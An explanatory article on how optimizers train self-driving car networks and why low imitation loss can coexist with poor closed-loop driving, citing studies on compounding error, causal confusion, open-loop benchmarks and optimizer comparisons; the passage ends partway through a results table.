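# Optimizers in the training of self-driving cars, and why a low training loss does not show safe driving

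## What does an optimizer do when a car learns to drive?

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake in response to what its sensors detect. Neural networks now do much of that work. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It converts numbers from cameras, radar or laser scanners into other numbers, such as a steering angle or a planned path. During training, an algorithm called the optimizer sets the parameters by changing them a little at a time to reduce a measure of the network's error.

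The idea dates from 1988, when Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small network that steered a converted Chevy van from camera and laser images. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues revived it at the chipmaker NVIDIA in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), training a network of about 250,000 parameters on some 72 hours of recorded human driving.

### Separate modules or one network

The older design splits driving into modules. Perception finds the cars, pedestrians, lanes and traffic lights. Prediction estimates where the other road users will go, and planning picks a path for the car. Engineers develop each module on its own and pass its output, such as a box around each vehicle, to the next. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, find this design easier to interpret and debug. But they object that the modules have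 different objectives. Engineers train a detector for detection accuracy, while the planner is designed for safety and comfort. Errors also build up as they pass from module to module.

The alternative is an end-to-end system, which turns raw sensor data into a trajectory (the positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds) or directly into steering and pedal commands. Training adjusts the whole system together, so an error in the planned path can change how the system processes camera images.

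Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the end-to-end approach. Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice president at the robotaxi operator Waymo, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet his company's safety standard. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for it without test results comparing the two designs.

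In practice the two camps are closer than this suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with distinct components, but error signals still pass back through all of them during training. The system also outputs explicit objects and road features, and a separate layer on board checks each trajectory. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov considers "end-to-end" a way of training, not an architecture. That is probably the most useful way to take the term, because it tells you how much of the car's software is trained on a single objective.

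### Loss, gradient and update

Researchers call the learned function from what the car observes to what it does, or plans to do, a policy. The simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning, which means training the policy to reproduce recorded human driving. Suppose the recordings contain N moments, each with a situation s and the action a that the human took. Write π for the policy and θ for its parameters. The behaviour cloning loss is then

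L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where ℓ measures the distance between the policy's action and the human's, and the sum runs over all N moments. For ℓ, Bojarski and colleagues used the squared difference between two steering commands. They wrote each command as one divided by the turning radius, which makes driving straight ahead a zero instead of an infinity.

The loss is an average over the training data, so the data chosen before training affects what the optimizer minimizes. The NVIDIA team kept only recordings in which the driver stayed in a lane. They also increased the share of curves, because a network trained on ordinary driving would be biased towards going straight.

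The optimizer uses the gradient to determine which way to move each parameter to lower the loss. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. A procedure called backpropagation computes it by working backwards from the network's output. Going through all the recordings for every adjustment would take too long, so training estimates the gradient from a batch, a small random sample of the data.

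Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the plainest optimizer. With g for the batch's gradient, it makes the update

θ ← θ − ηg

The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and "stochastic" refers to the random choice of batch. Training repeats the update many thousands of times, and engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. Somebody eventually has to choose one checkpoint to put in a car.

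Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed a more elaborate rule, which *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts among the most commonly used optimizers of its kind. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). At step t it computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θ ← θ − α m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

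The average m smooths out the noise between batches, and v tracks how large the gradient usually is. Both start at zero, so they are too small in the early steps, and the third line corrects this. Kingma and Ba's default settings are α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where ε prevents division by zero. Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, so under ordinary conditions no parameter moves by much more than α in one step.

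### One step by hand

A simple steering model might have a single parameter, θ. Its input x is the car's distance to the right of the lane centre, in metres, and its output θx is how far to turn the wheel to the left, in degrees. An example batch holds two moments from a human's drive. The driver turned the wheel 2 degrees at 0.5 metres off centre and 3 degrees at 1 metre.

Suppose θ starts at 1. The model's outputs are then 0.5 and 1 degrees, which are 1.5 and 2 degrees below the driver's. With squared error, the loss is (2.25 + 4)/2 = 3.125. The gradient is the average of 2(θx − a)x over the two moments, or (−1.5 − 4)/2 = −2.75. It is negative, so the loss falls as θ rises.

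- **SGD**, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves θ to 1 + 0.1 × 2.75 = 1.275. The loss drops to about 2.42.
- **Adam**, with its default settings, gets m = 0.1 × (−2.75) = −0.275 and v = 0.001 × 7.5625 ≈ 0.00756. The correction turns these into −2.75 and 7.5625. Dividing −2.75 by the square root of 7.5625, which is 2.75, gives −1, so θ moves by 0.001 to 1.001.

Adam's step is smaller here only because its default α is small. The more important difference is how the two optimizers respond to the scale of the loss. If someone multiplies the loss by 100, for instance by changing units, SGD's step grows to 27.5 and moves θ far past any sensible value, while Adam's first step stays at 0.001. This matters in a large network, where gradients can differ enormously in size between parameters.

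If training continues on these two moments, both optimizers move θ toward 3.2, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.1. The loss cannot reach zero because no single value of θ matches both of the driver's choices. SGD comes within 0.003 of 3.2 in 50 steps, while Adam at its default setting needs more than 2,000.

Adding a comfort penalty to the loss, equal to the square of the steering angle, changes the objective but not the optimizer. The minimum shifts to θ = 1.6, and a car half a metre off centre gets 0.8 degrees of steering instead of 1.6. SGD and Adam will both find the new value, with no more sign of trouble than before. The optimizer determines how training pursues an objective set by the people who write the loss and pick the data.

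The toy loss is convex, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point, and Kingma and Ba's proof that Adam converges applies only to convex losses. A real network's loss has a far more irregular shape, with many parameter settings that score about equally well, and the choice of optimizer can affect which of them training reaches. But the optimizer still works only from the loss. If the loss has no term for collisions, a collision raises the loss only by the difference between what the car did and what the human did.

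### The planner that runs in the car

Many self-driving cars also perform a kind of optimization that doesn't adjust a network. While the car drives, a planner searches for the trajectory that minimizes a cost function. In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020), for example, the system generates a set of candidate trajectories at every planning step, scores each one, and carries out the one with the lowest cost. The score includes terms for collision, lane boundaries, traffic lights, comfort, route and progress.

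Suppose a parked van blocks half the lane, and the planner has three candidates with these made-up costs:

| Candidate | Collision | Comfort | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Move out around it | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The car moves out around the van. If an engineer multiplies the weight of the collision term by ten, the totals become 7, 12 and 60, and the car stops. The engineer has not trained the network or changed any of its parameters.

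The costs can be tuned by hand or learned in training. *QuAD* (2024) uses a planner with hand-tuned costs as the expert that other systems learn to imitate. In *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021), a network produces a map of costs for each future moment, and the planner uses these maps to look up the cost of any trajectory. According to *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), some of the training for learned costs goes to parts of the map that the car could never reach, and planners with learned costs have often done worse than networks that output a trajectory directly.

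These terms are easy to confuse. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) calls its run-time planner an "optimizer", and training adjusts that planner's cost weights along with the rest of the system. Here "optimizer" always means the training algorithm, and the objective is usually the loss it lowers. In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error, the objective is the reward it raises.

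A system that Waymo researchers built shows the training optimizer, the objective and the run-time choice side by side. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained networks to predict how road users will move:

- **The optimizer** was AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step. It worked on batches of 512 examples, with a learning rate that climbed to 0.0002 over the first 3,000 steps and then declined to a tenth of that.
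- **The objective** was cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network gives a higher probability to the movements that really followed.
- **The run-time choice** came afterwards, in simulated driving. The network generated 128 possible trajectories, and a formula picked one that lay close to the others on average, with a bonus for progress along the route. The simulated car followed it for a tenth of a second before the process started over.

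The size of that bonus affected how assertively a car drove. To compare the networks fairly, the team had to tune the bonus separately for each one so that they all drove about equally assertively. If two of these cars behaved differently in traffic, an observer could not have told from that alone whether the training or the bonus was the cause.

### Written answers and driving

Researchers can test the result in two basic ways. In open-loop evaluation, they give the policy recorded situations and measure how far its planned trajectories lie from what the human driver did. The policy's plans don't affect the next situation, which comes from the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy drives, in simulation or on a road, and its actions affect which situations it meets next.

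Pomerleau tested ALVINN both on images and on the road. On simulated road images that it had not trained on, the network chose a steering direction within two steps of the correct one, on a 45-step scale, about 90% of the time. Pomerleau then let it steer the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus, at half a metre per second.

The NVIDIA team built a simulator that played back video from a human's drive, shifting each image to match where the car would have been if the network had been steering. Whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator put it back and counted an intervention. On the road afterwards, the network steered for about 98% of a typical drive in New Jersey, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads. A person steered for the rest, about 36 seconds in every half hour.

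A simulator like this is only partly closed-loop, because the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video and argues for simulated traffic that reacts to the car.

Bojarski and colleagues warned that a car would slowly drift off the road if its network were trained only on good human driving, because the network would have no examples of recovering from a mistake. They therefore added images showing the view from off-centre and rotated positions, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

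## Why can a policy that copies human drivers closely still drive badly?

The off-centre images that Bojarski and colleagues added to their training data addressed one case of covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets when it drives. A policy in control of a car can end up in situations that recordings of human driving hardly cover. A low training loss does not reveal this problem, because the loss is calculated only on the situations that the human drivers got into.

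Covariate shift can make a policy drive badly in two ways. In compounding error, a small mistake puts the car in an unfamiliar situation, where the policy makes a larger mistake and the situation becomes even less familiar. The policy may also have learned to rely on a cue that accompanied the human's actions in the recordings but did not cause them. Such a cue can become useless or harmful once the policy is in control.

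### Compounding error

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the harm from small mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result precisely. Divide a drive into T decisions, and give each one a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 1 whenever the car is out of its lane. Let J(π*) be the expected total cost when the human expert drives, and J(π) the expected total when the policy drives. Let ε be the policy's error rate on the expert's drives: the probability, averaged over the T decisions, that it would choose a different action from the expert. Then

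J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

The derivation of the T² starts with the expert and the policy in the same spot in the same traffic. As long as they choose the same actions, they meet the same situations and receive the same penalties. So the chance that they first differ at decision t is at most ε_t, the policy's error rate at that point in the expert's drives. The chance that they have differed by decision t is at most ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_t, which cannot exceed the sum over the whole drive, Tε.

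After that, ε gives no information about the policy's behaviour, because it describes only the expert's situations. The bound therefore uses the worst case, an extra cost of 1 at every remaining decision. The expected extra cost is then at most Tε at any single decision and at most T × Tε = εT² over all T decisions.

A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes T = 300 decisions in a 30-second drive. If it disagrees with the expert on one decision in a thousand (ε = 0.001), the bound on the extra cost is 0.001 × 300² = 90 units, out of a possible 300. If each mistake added one unit of cost and had no further effect, the expected extra cost would be 0.001 × 300 = 0.3 units.

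An average of 90 is possible. Suppose the policy errs on the first decision 30% of the time and makes no later mistakes on the expert's drives. Its average error rate is still 0.001. If the car never recovers from that first mistake, it accumulates 300 units in 30% of drives, or 90 per drive on average. If the same error rate is spread evenly over the drive and the car still never recovers, the average is about 41, because many of the mistakes come late.

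This is a worst case. A car can usually recover from a small error, such as drifting ten centimetres to the left. Ross and colleagues give a second bound that accounts for recovery, replacing εT² with uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert needs at most a second to recover, u is about 10 and the bound falls to 3 units. But here ε has to be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself brings about, and recordings of a human do not show that rate. DAgger, the training method that the same paper proposes, collects the expert's actions in those situations.

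The εT² bound also assumes that ε is the true error rate on new drives by the expert, which can be higher than the network's error on the drives it trained on. The bound also counts any difference from the expert as an error, however small, which is a serious problem for steering.

### Steering angles and exponential growth

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a policy will practically never match the human's angle exactly. If every difference counts as an error, the policy's error rate is 1 even if it is never off by more than a hundredth of a degree. The bound for the 30-second drive then becomes 90,000 units, even though the drive can accumulate at most 300.

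Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, examined what happens if a policy can come close to the actions it copies but can't match them exactly. They find existing theory fairly reassuring for discrete actions, such as moves in a board game, because the harm from imitation errors grows at most polynomially with the horizon (the number of decisions). Recent work by Foster and colleagues suggests that, with a suitable loss, a longer horizon may not increase this harm at all. Rounding the steering angle to a fixed set of values, as ALVINN did, would make exact matches possible, but the rounding error can also compound.

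They proved that with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially even in problems that look easy. In their main theorem, the expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that its action changes gradually with the situation. The system it controls is stable, so the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially whether the expert is in control or the controls stay at zero. The learner has n recordings of the expert, doesn't know how the system responds to actions, and cannot practise. It must return what the paper calls a simple policy, one that is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds either no randomness or the same random noise in every state.

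Write ε_n for the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own data. There are problems of this kind in which every simple policy has an error of at least

C × min(1.05ᴴ × ε_n, cap)

when it is in control, where H is the horizon and C is a constant. The cap gets lower if the policy may react more sharply to changes in the situation. The factor 1.05ᴴ passes 1,000 after 142 steps. The theorem holds for any method of learning from recordings alone, including reinforcement learning on recorded data.

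A system whose state is a single number x helps show why close copying can fail. At each step, x becomes either 1.1x + u or −1.1x + u, where u is the policy's action. The expert always keeps x at zero, so the correct sign can't be learned from its recordings. Suppose the policy makes a small error and then tries to correct it with u = −1.1x. If the sign is plus, the error disappears in one step. If the sign is minus, every step multiplies the error by −2.2. No action that is a fixed multiple of x shrinks the error for both signs.

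This toy system is unstable, while the one in the main theorem would settle by itself if the policy did nothing, though such a policy would not copy the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two stable systems that look identical in the recordings, and every simple policy that matches the recorded actions destabilizes one of them. They also prove a worse result for systems that are unstable without control, where the factor can be 2ᴴ, again up to a cap, and no choice of policy avoids it.

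It is uncertain how much of this applies to cars. The theorems show that bad problems exist, but nobody has shown that driving is one of them. A car is not stable in the strong sense, because if it points slightly away from the lane direction, it keeps moving further from the lane centre until somebody corrects it. But the result holds only when the learner does not know how the system responds, and engineers have good models of how a car responds to its steering wheel. They have much poorer models of how other drivers respond to the car.

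The paper describes two ways to avoid this problem. One is to collect expert data that cover the area around the expert's usual path as well as the path itself. If the expert also steers back to the path reliably and the policy's error on the expert's data is small enough, ordinary behaviour cloning works. The control error then exceeds the error on the data by a factor that grows only in proportion to the horizon. Randomly disturbing the expert's controls can produce such data, and the NVIDIA team's off-centre images served a similar purpose.

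The other option is a richer kind of policy. Simchowitz and colleagues tested several on an artificial system built to be hard. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the policy performed worse when run as training went on, even though its loss on held-out recordings fell. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies. Among the learned policies, diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did best, particularly with action chunking. A policy with action chunking plans several actions at once and carries them all out before it takes in new information. Chunking kept errors from growing exponentially in the experiment, where the system was stable by itself. In traffic, it also delays the response to a pedestrian who steps out halfway through a chunk.

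### The wrong cue

Sometimes a policy drives badly because it learned the wrong reason for the human's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A camera records both the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can predict the braking in the recordings very well from the light. On the road it will not start to brake, because the light stays off until somebody brakes. A policy trained on the same images with the dashboard covered has to use what is on the road, such as a pedestrian in front of the car, so it drives better even though it has less information.

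Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies a human driver's action but does not cause it, such as a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Only some parts of what the policy observes cause the human's action, and the rest are nuisance variables. The previous situation and the previous action influence both the nuisance variables and the human's next action, so the two tend to occur together. Held-out recordings do not expose the mistake, because a human was driving there too and the same correlation holds. The correlation breaks down when the policy takes over and its own previous actions determine whether the light is on. Switching on the light by hand could reveal the difference, since it would not make a human driver brake, but recordings alone cannot show in general which variables cause the action.

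To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations, using several standard control tasks and Atari games. One policy in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. But those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others when put in control, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had a lower loss on held-out data than its counterpart but scored lower in play.

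They also point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two driving policies had the same architecture, but one also received the car's recent path:

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

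The policy with more information predicted human driving better and drove worse. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. That may be an overstatement, because the collision counts varied a great deal and Wang and colleagues didn't test what caused the difference. The result is still consistent with causal confusion, and two other driving studies that de Haan and colleagues cite also found that adding history made the policy worse.

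*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a form of causal confusion in which a policy infers the previous action from recent observations and repeats it. Repeating it usually matches the human driver's next action, because human drivers rarely change what they are doing from one tenth of a second to the next. Researchers are still working on causal confusion. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that it typically produces low open-loop loss but poor closed-loop performance. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses recordings of where humans look to guide a policy towards the right cues, still calls it common.

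### The car that stays stopped

If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the car records ten decisions a second, the wait produces about 299 examples of staying stopped and one of pulling away. A policy that has learned "if the speed is zero, stay at zero" gets 299 of the 300 right without using the color of the light. Learning to use the color as well would lower the loss only slightly.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) calls this the inertia problem and measures it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The policy received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, such as to take the next right. It imitated a program that had access to the exact state of the simulation. In the tests, the policy had to reach a destination within a time limit without a collision, in an empty town, regular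 traffic or dense traffic. A failure counted as inertia if the car had stood still for at least the last eight seconds without trying to use the throttle.

Among policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of attempts that failed through inertia rose with the amount of data. In most conditions, the policy trained on 10 hours had the best overall results. All the data came from one simulated town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so the extra hours added little variety. The result doesn't show that a large and varied dataset would have the same effect.

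A policy that works from a single image needs to know the car's speed to decide whether to accelerate, so removing the speed input would not solve the problem. Codevilla and colleagues trained the network to estimate speed from the image alongside its main task, which led it to pick up visual signs of how fast a car should be moving, such as free space ahead or a traffic light. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Results also varied considerably with the random seed used in training, and some cars still stopped and failed to restart.

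### Planning without cameras

Striking evidence that a policy can score well by relying on the wrong cue comes from nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. Researchers use it for open-loop evaluation, mainly by measuring displacement error, the distance between the planned and recorded positions. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), from a team at Baidu, tested a small network that received no camera images or laser scans, only inputs such as the car's speed and recent path. Its overall performance matched that of planners that used cameras, and its average displacement error was about 20% lower.

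The recent path was a questionable input, because the human driver had produced it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed it. Their version, Ego-MLP, received only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle (its heading) and a driving command. They compared it with two well-known end-to-end systems, UniAD and VAD, each with and without information about the car's own motion. The figures are averages over plans one, two and three seconds ahead:

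| Planner | Displacement error | Collisions | Curb collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, without own motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, with own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, without own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, with own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP, own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

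Ego-MLP had the lowest displacement error in the table, although it could not detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues attribute much of this result to the data, since 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. They introduced the last column, which counts how often a planned path hits the edge of the road, because the usual measures hardly penalize a plan for leaving the road. Ego-MLP does worse on this measure than the two full systems but better than VAD without own motion, so the measure only partly reveals that Ego-MLP can't see the road.

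Nobody would put a network with no cameras in a car, so the result for VAD, which has cameras, is more worrying. When Li and colleagues replaced all of its camera images with blank ones, its ability to detect objects collapsed, but its planned paths hardly changed. When they altered the speed input instead, the paths changed a great deal. At a false speed of 100 metres per second they became wildly impractical, although no sensible planner could do much with that input. VAD had learned to detect objects in the camera images, but it planned its paths mostly without using them.

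Later benchmarks make it harder to score well without cameras, some more than others. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a network that uses only the car's own motion. On NAVSIM, which scores four-second plans for safety, progress and comfort, this network gets 65.6 points, against 85.4 for the paper's camera-based system and 94.5 for a human driver. On a Waymo benchmark of rare and dangerous situations, which human raters helped to score, the gap is much smaller, at 7.31 without cameras, 7.51 with them and 8.10 for the human driver. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) tests whether planners rely on the car's own motion by feeding them false speeds on nuScenes and two other benchmarks.

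### An expert who sees too much

A policy can also fail because its observations lack the right cue. This happens easily in simulation, where the expert is often a program that reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator. The policy that learns from it, usually called the student, has only simulated sensors.

Suppose a van is parked at the roadside, and in one case out of 50 a pedestrian is about to step out from behind it. The expert can tell, so it stops in that case and passes at 40 km/h in the other 49. The student receives the same input in all 50 cases. If training minimizes the squared difference from the expert's speed, the speed with the lowest loss is the average, 39.2 km/h. A careful human who couldn't see behind the van would slow down every time, but the data contain no example of that. Neither more data from the same expert nor a better optimizer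 would help.

Nguyen and colleagues studied this mismatch in CARLA. They started with PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert, and TransFuser++, a student that uses cameras and a laser scanner. They changed the expert so that its decisions depended on things the student could observe. The new expert, LEAD, ignores road users outside the student's camera view and traffic lights that the cameras can't show. It also allows for the student's uncertainty by slowing down at night and in heavy rain, leaving more room for oncoming traffic when it turns across a junction, and braking when a visible hazard is near, even if an exact calculation predicts no collision.

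They then trained the same student once with each expert, on the same amount of driving in the same places. The main measure was CARLA's driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions. With the new expert, the student's average score over three training runs rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, whose routes are about two kilometres long, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive, whose routes are about 150 metres long. The two experts scored almost the same, 73 each on the long routes and about 97 on the short ones, so the student improved because the new expert was easier to copy, not a better driver.

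The experiment doesn't separate the effects of each change. Some changes hide information from the expert, while others only make it more cautious. Caution might help a student that makes small errors, regardless of what the expert can see.

A second mismatch concerned the route. The expert followed a detailed path, while the student received one target point at a time, sometimes far ahead or in the next lane. The student had learned to steer straight for this point, even with an obstacle in the way. Nguyen and colleagues changed the network so that it combined the target point with the sensor data earlier, and then supplied three points instead of one:

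| Student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| LEAD expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point combined with sensor data earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data, more sensors, larger network | 62 | 95.2 |

Most kinds of infraction became rarer, but the car left its route more often. The target point was the wrong cue to steer by, but steering toward it had pulled the car back whenever it drifted. With that cue weakened, the car no longer corrected some of its drift.

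The last row shows that much of the paper's headline score of 95 comes from extra data and hardware. The best student still drives worse than its expert, finishing 86.8% of the short routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for LEAD. On much longer routes in a town it had not trained on, the student scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted version of the score, compared with 58.5 for PDM-Lite. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the limits of behaviour cloning, such as compounding error and the lack of examples of getting back on route, but they did not measure how much each contributes.

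They also don't establish whether the lesson applies to human demonstrations. A human driver can't see through a van, but may hear a siren, make eye contact with another driver or remember that a school lets out at three. If the recordings contain only camera images, the policy must learn to reproduce the human's reactions without the information that caused them.

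## Does the choice of optimizer change how the car drives?

Many parameter settings have similar losses, and the optimizer can affect which of them training reaches, so it could change how the car drives even where it hardly changes the loss. The direct comparisons of optimizers are small, and they don't show that any one optimizer produces better driving. There is stronger evidence that random noise in training affects the driving, whichever optimizer is used.

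### Eight optimizers compared

Martinez, Montiel and Martinez (2022), in *Comparative study of optimization algorithms on convolutional network for autonomous driving*, trained a ResNet, a common type of image network, with eight optimizers: SGD, Adam, five relatives of Adam (Adagrad, Adadelta, RMSprop, Adamax and Nadam) and a method called Ftrl. They wanted a system that turns camera images directly into control actions. SGD did best and Ftrl worst, but Martinez and colleagues call these results preliminary. They judged the networks by convergence, accuracy, recall and F1 score (which combines recall with precision), and a network can score well on all four without ever driving.

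In *Optimizing Steering Angle Prediction in Self-Driving Vehicles Using Evolutionary Convolutional Neural Networks*, Khawaldeh, Mora and Faris (2024) compared the same eight optimizers and did let the networks drive. They used NVIDIA's 2016 network design and a simple simulator from the online school Udacity. A person drove around the simulator's Lake Track, and 3,882 images remained after the team removed duplicates and images with the wheel straight. They trained the network 30 times with each optimizer. They later recorded more driving on the same track to make a second dataset of 11,658 images.

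The driving test was three laps of the Lake Track, about 3.3 km in total. The table gives one result per optimizer and dataset. The loss is the squared steering error on held-out images from the first dataset.

| Optimizer | Loss | Distance, first dataset | Distance, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSprop | 0.0755 | 737 m | 3 laps |
| Nadam | 0.0802 | 3 laps | 3 laps |
| Adam | 0.0839 | 3 laps | 3 laps |
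| Adamax | 0.0889 | 384 m | 3 laps |
| SGD | 0.1076 | 349 m | 3 laps |
| Adagrad | 0.1084 | 218 m | 339 m |
| Adadelta | 0.1333 | 260 m | 218 m |
| Ftrl | 0.1563 | 265 m | 255 m |

SGD ranked first in Martinez and colleagues' comparison but fifth in this one. Ftrl ranked last in both, and here its network never changed the steering angle. The data mattered at least as much as the optimizer, since the second dataset allowed networks trained with three more optimizers to complete the test.

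Khawaldeh and colleagues also tested the networks on the Jungle Track, which has many more bends and wasn't in the training data. Of the networks trained on the second dataset, only the Adam network finished three laps, and it left the road once before recovering. The RMSprop network drove 287 metres, SGD 216 and Nadam about 27. Nadam is Adam with a small change to how it uses the running average of the gradient, and the two networks had similar losses. The change in the update rule seems unlikely to explain why one network drove 27 metres and the other 4.5 kilometres. An unlucky training run or a single awkward bend could also be the cause, and one attempt per network isn't enough to tell which it was.

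Another problem is that the team left every optimizer's learning rate at its default value. A small default step can make an optimizer look slow, as the one-parameter steering example showed, so a comparison at default settings partly reflects the default learning rates.

The study proposed a genetic algorithm, which searches for good parameters without using gradients. It keeps a population of 32 networks, picks the better half as parents, swaps short runs of parameters between them and makes some random changes. Starting from random networks, it reached a loss of 0.1417 after 50 generations, which beat only Ftrl. It worked better as a finishing step for networks that another optimizer had already trained. After Adam on the second dataset, it lowered the loss from 0.123 to 0.120, and the resulting network completed the Jungle Track without leaving the road. After RMSprop, it gave the lowest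 loss of all on the first dataset, 0.0709, but that network left the Lake Track after 863 metres.

Both comparisons are now mainly of historical interest. Neither includes AdamW, which Baniodeh and colleagues used to train Waymo networks, and steering around a track is a small part of what a modern planner does.

### Neighbouring checkpoints

In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) studied how much a policy's behaviour changes from one training step to the next. Their main task was Walker2d, in which a simulated two-legged figure has to walk without falling over. They did not study cars, but they trained the policy by behaviour cloning, the same method used to train a policy that copies human drivers.

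The expert was a network trained to walk by reinforcement learning. Block and colleagues recorded 1,000 of its walks, each 1,000 steps long, and trained a new network on 900 of them with AdamW in batches of 32. They made the problem as easy as they could. The expert and the simulator were deterministic, there was plenty of data, and the new network was large enough to represent the expert exactly.

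The cloning loss on held-out walks fell smoothly during training, but the reward for walking swung up and down. For one stretch of 10,000 training steps, the team tested the policy after every update from the same 20 starting positions. The average reward could change by more than half of its maximum between nearby checkpoints, while the cloning loss varied by less than 1% of its range.

They also took two checkpoints and shifted the parameters in small steps along the gradients of two random batches. The loss changed gradually, almost in a straight line, but the reward changed erratically. Good policies were very close to bad ones.

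Block and colleagues call the cause gradient variance amplification. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, so every update contains some noise. This noise hardly changes what the policy does in the recorded situations, but compounding error can magnify its effect when the policy is in control.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that two neighbouring checkpoints steer a vehicle along paths that are 1 mm apart, and the gap grows by 5% at every step. After 100 steps it is 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 131 mm, and after 200 steps it is more than 17 metres. If the gap instead shrank by 5% at every step, less than 0.01 mm would remain after 100 steps. The cloning loss measures error one step at a time, so it doesn't distinguish between these two cases. Simchowitz and colleagues later analysed the exponential growth in the first case, with batch noise as the source of the initial small error.

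### What failed and what helped

The team tried 278 variations. They tested a plain network and a transformer, which also received the previous 32 situations and actions. The table shows the gap between the highest and lowest average reward during the middle half of training. Rewards are scaled so that the expert's average is 1, and each figure is the median of three training runs.

| Training | Plain network | Transformer |
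|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| New recordings at every step | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Three times the weight decay | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Strong dropout | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Faster learning-rate decay | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Batches 16 times as large | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Averaged parameters | 0.03 | 0.10 |

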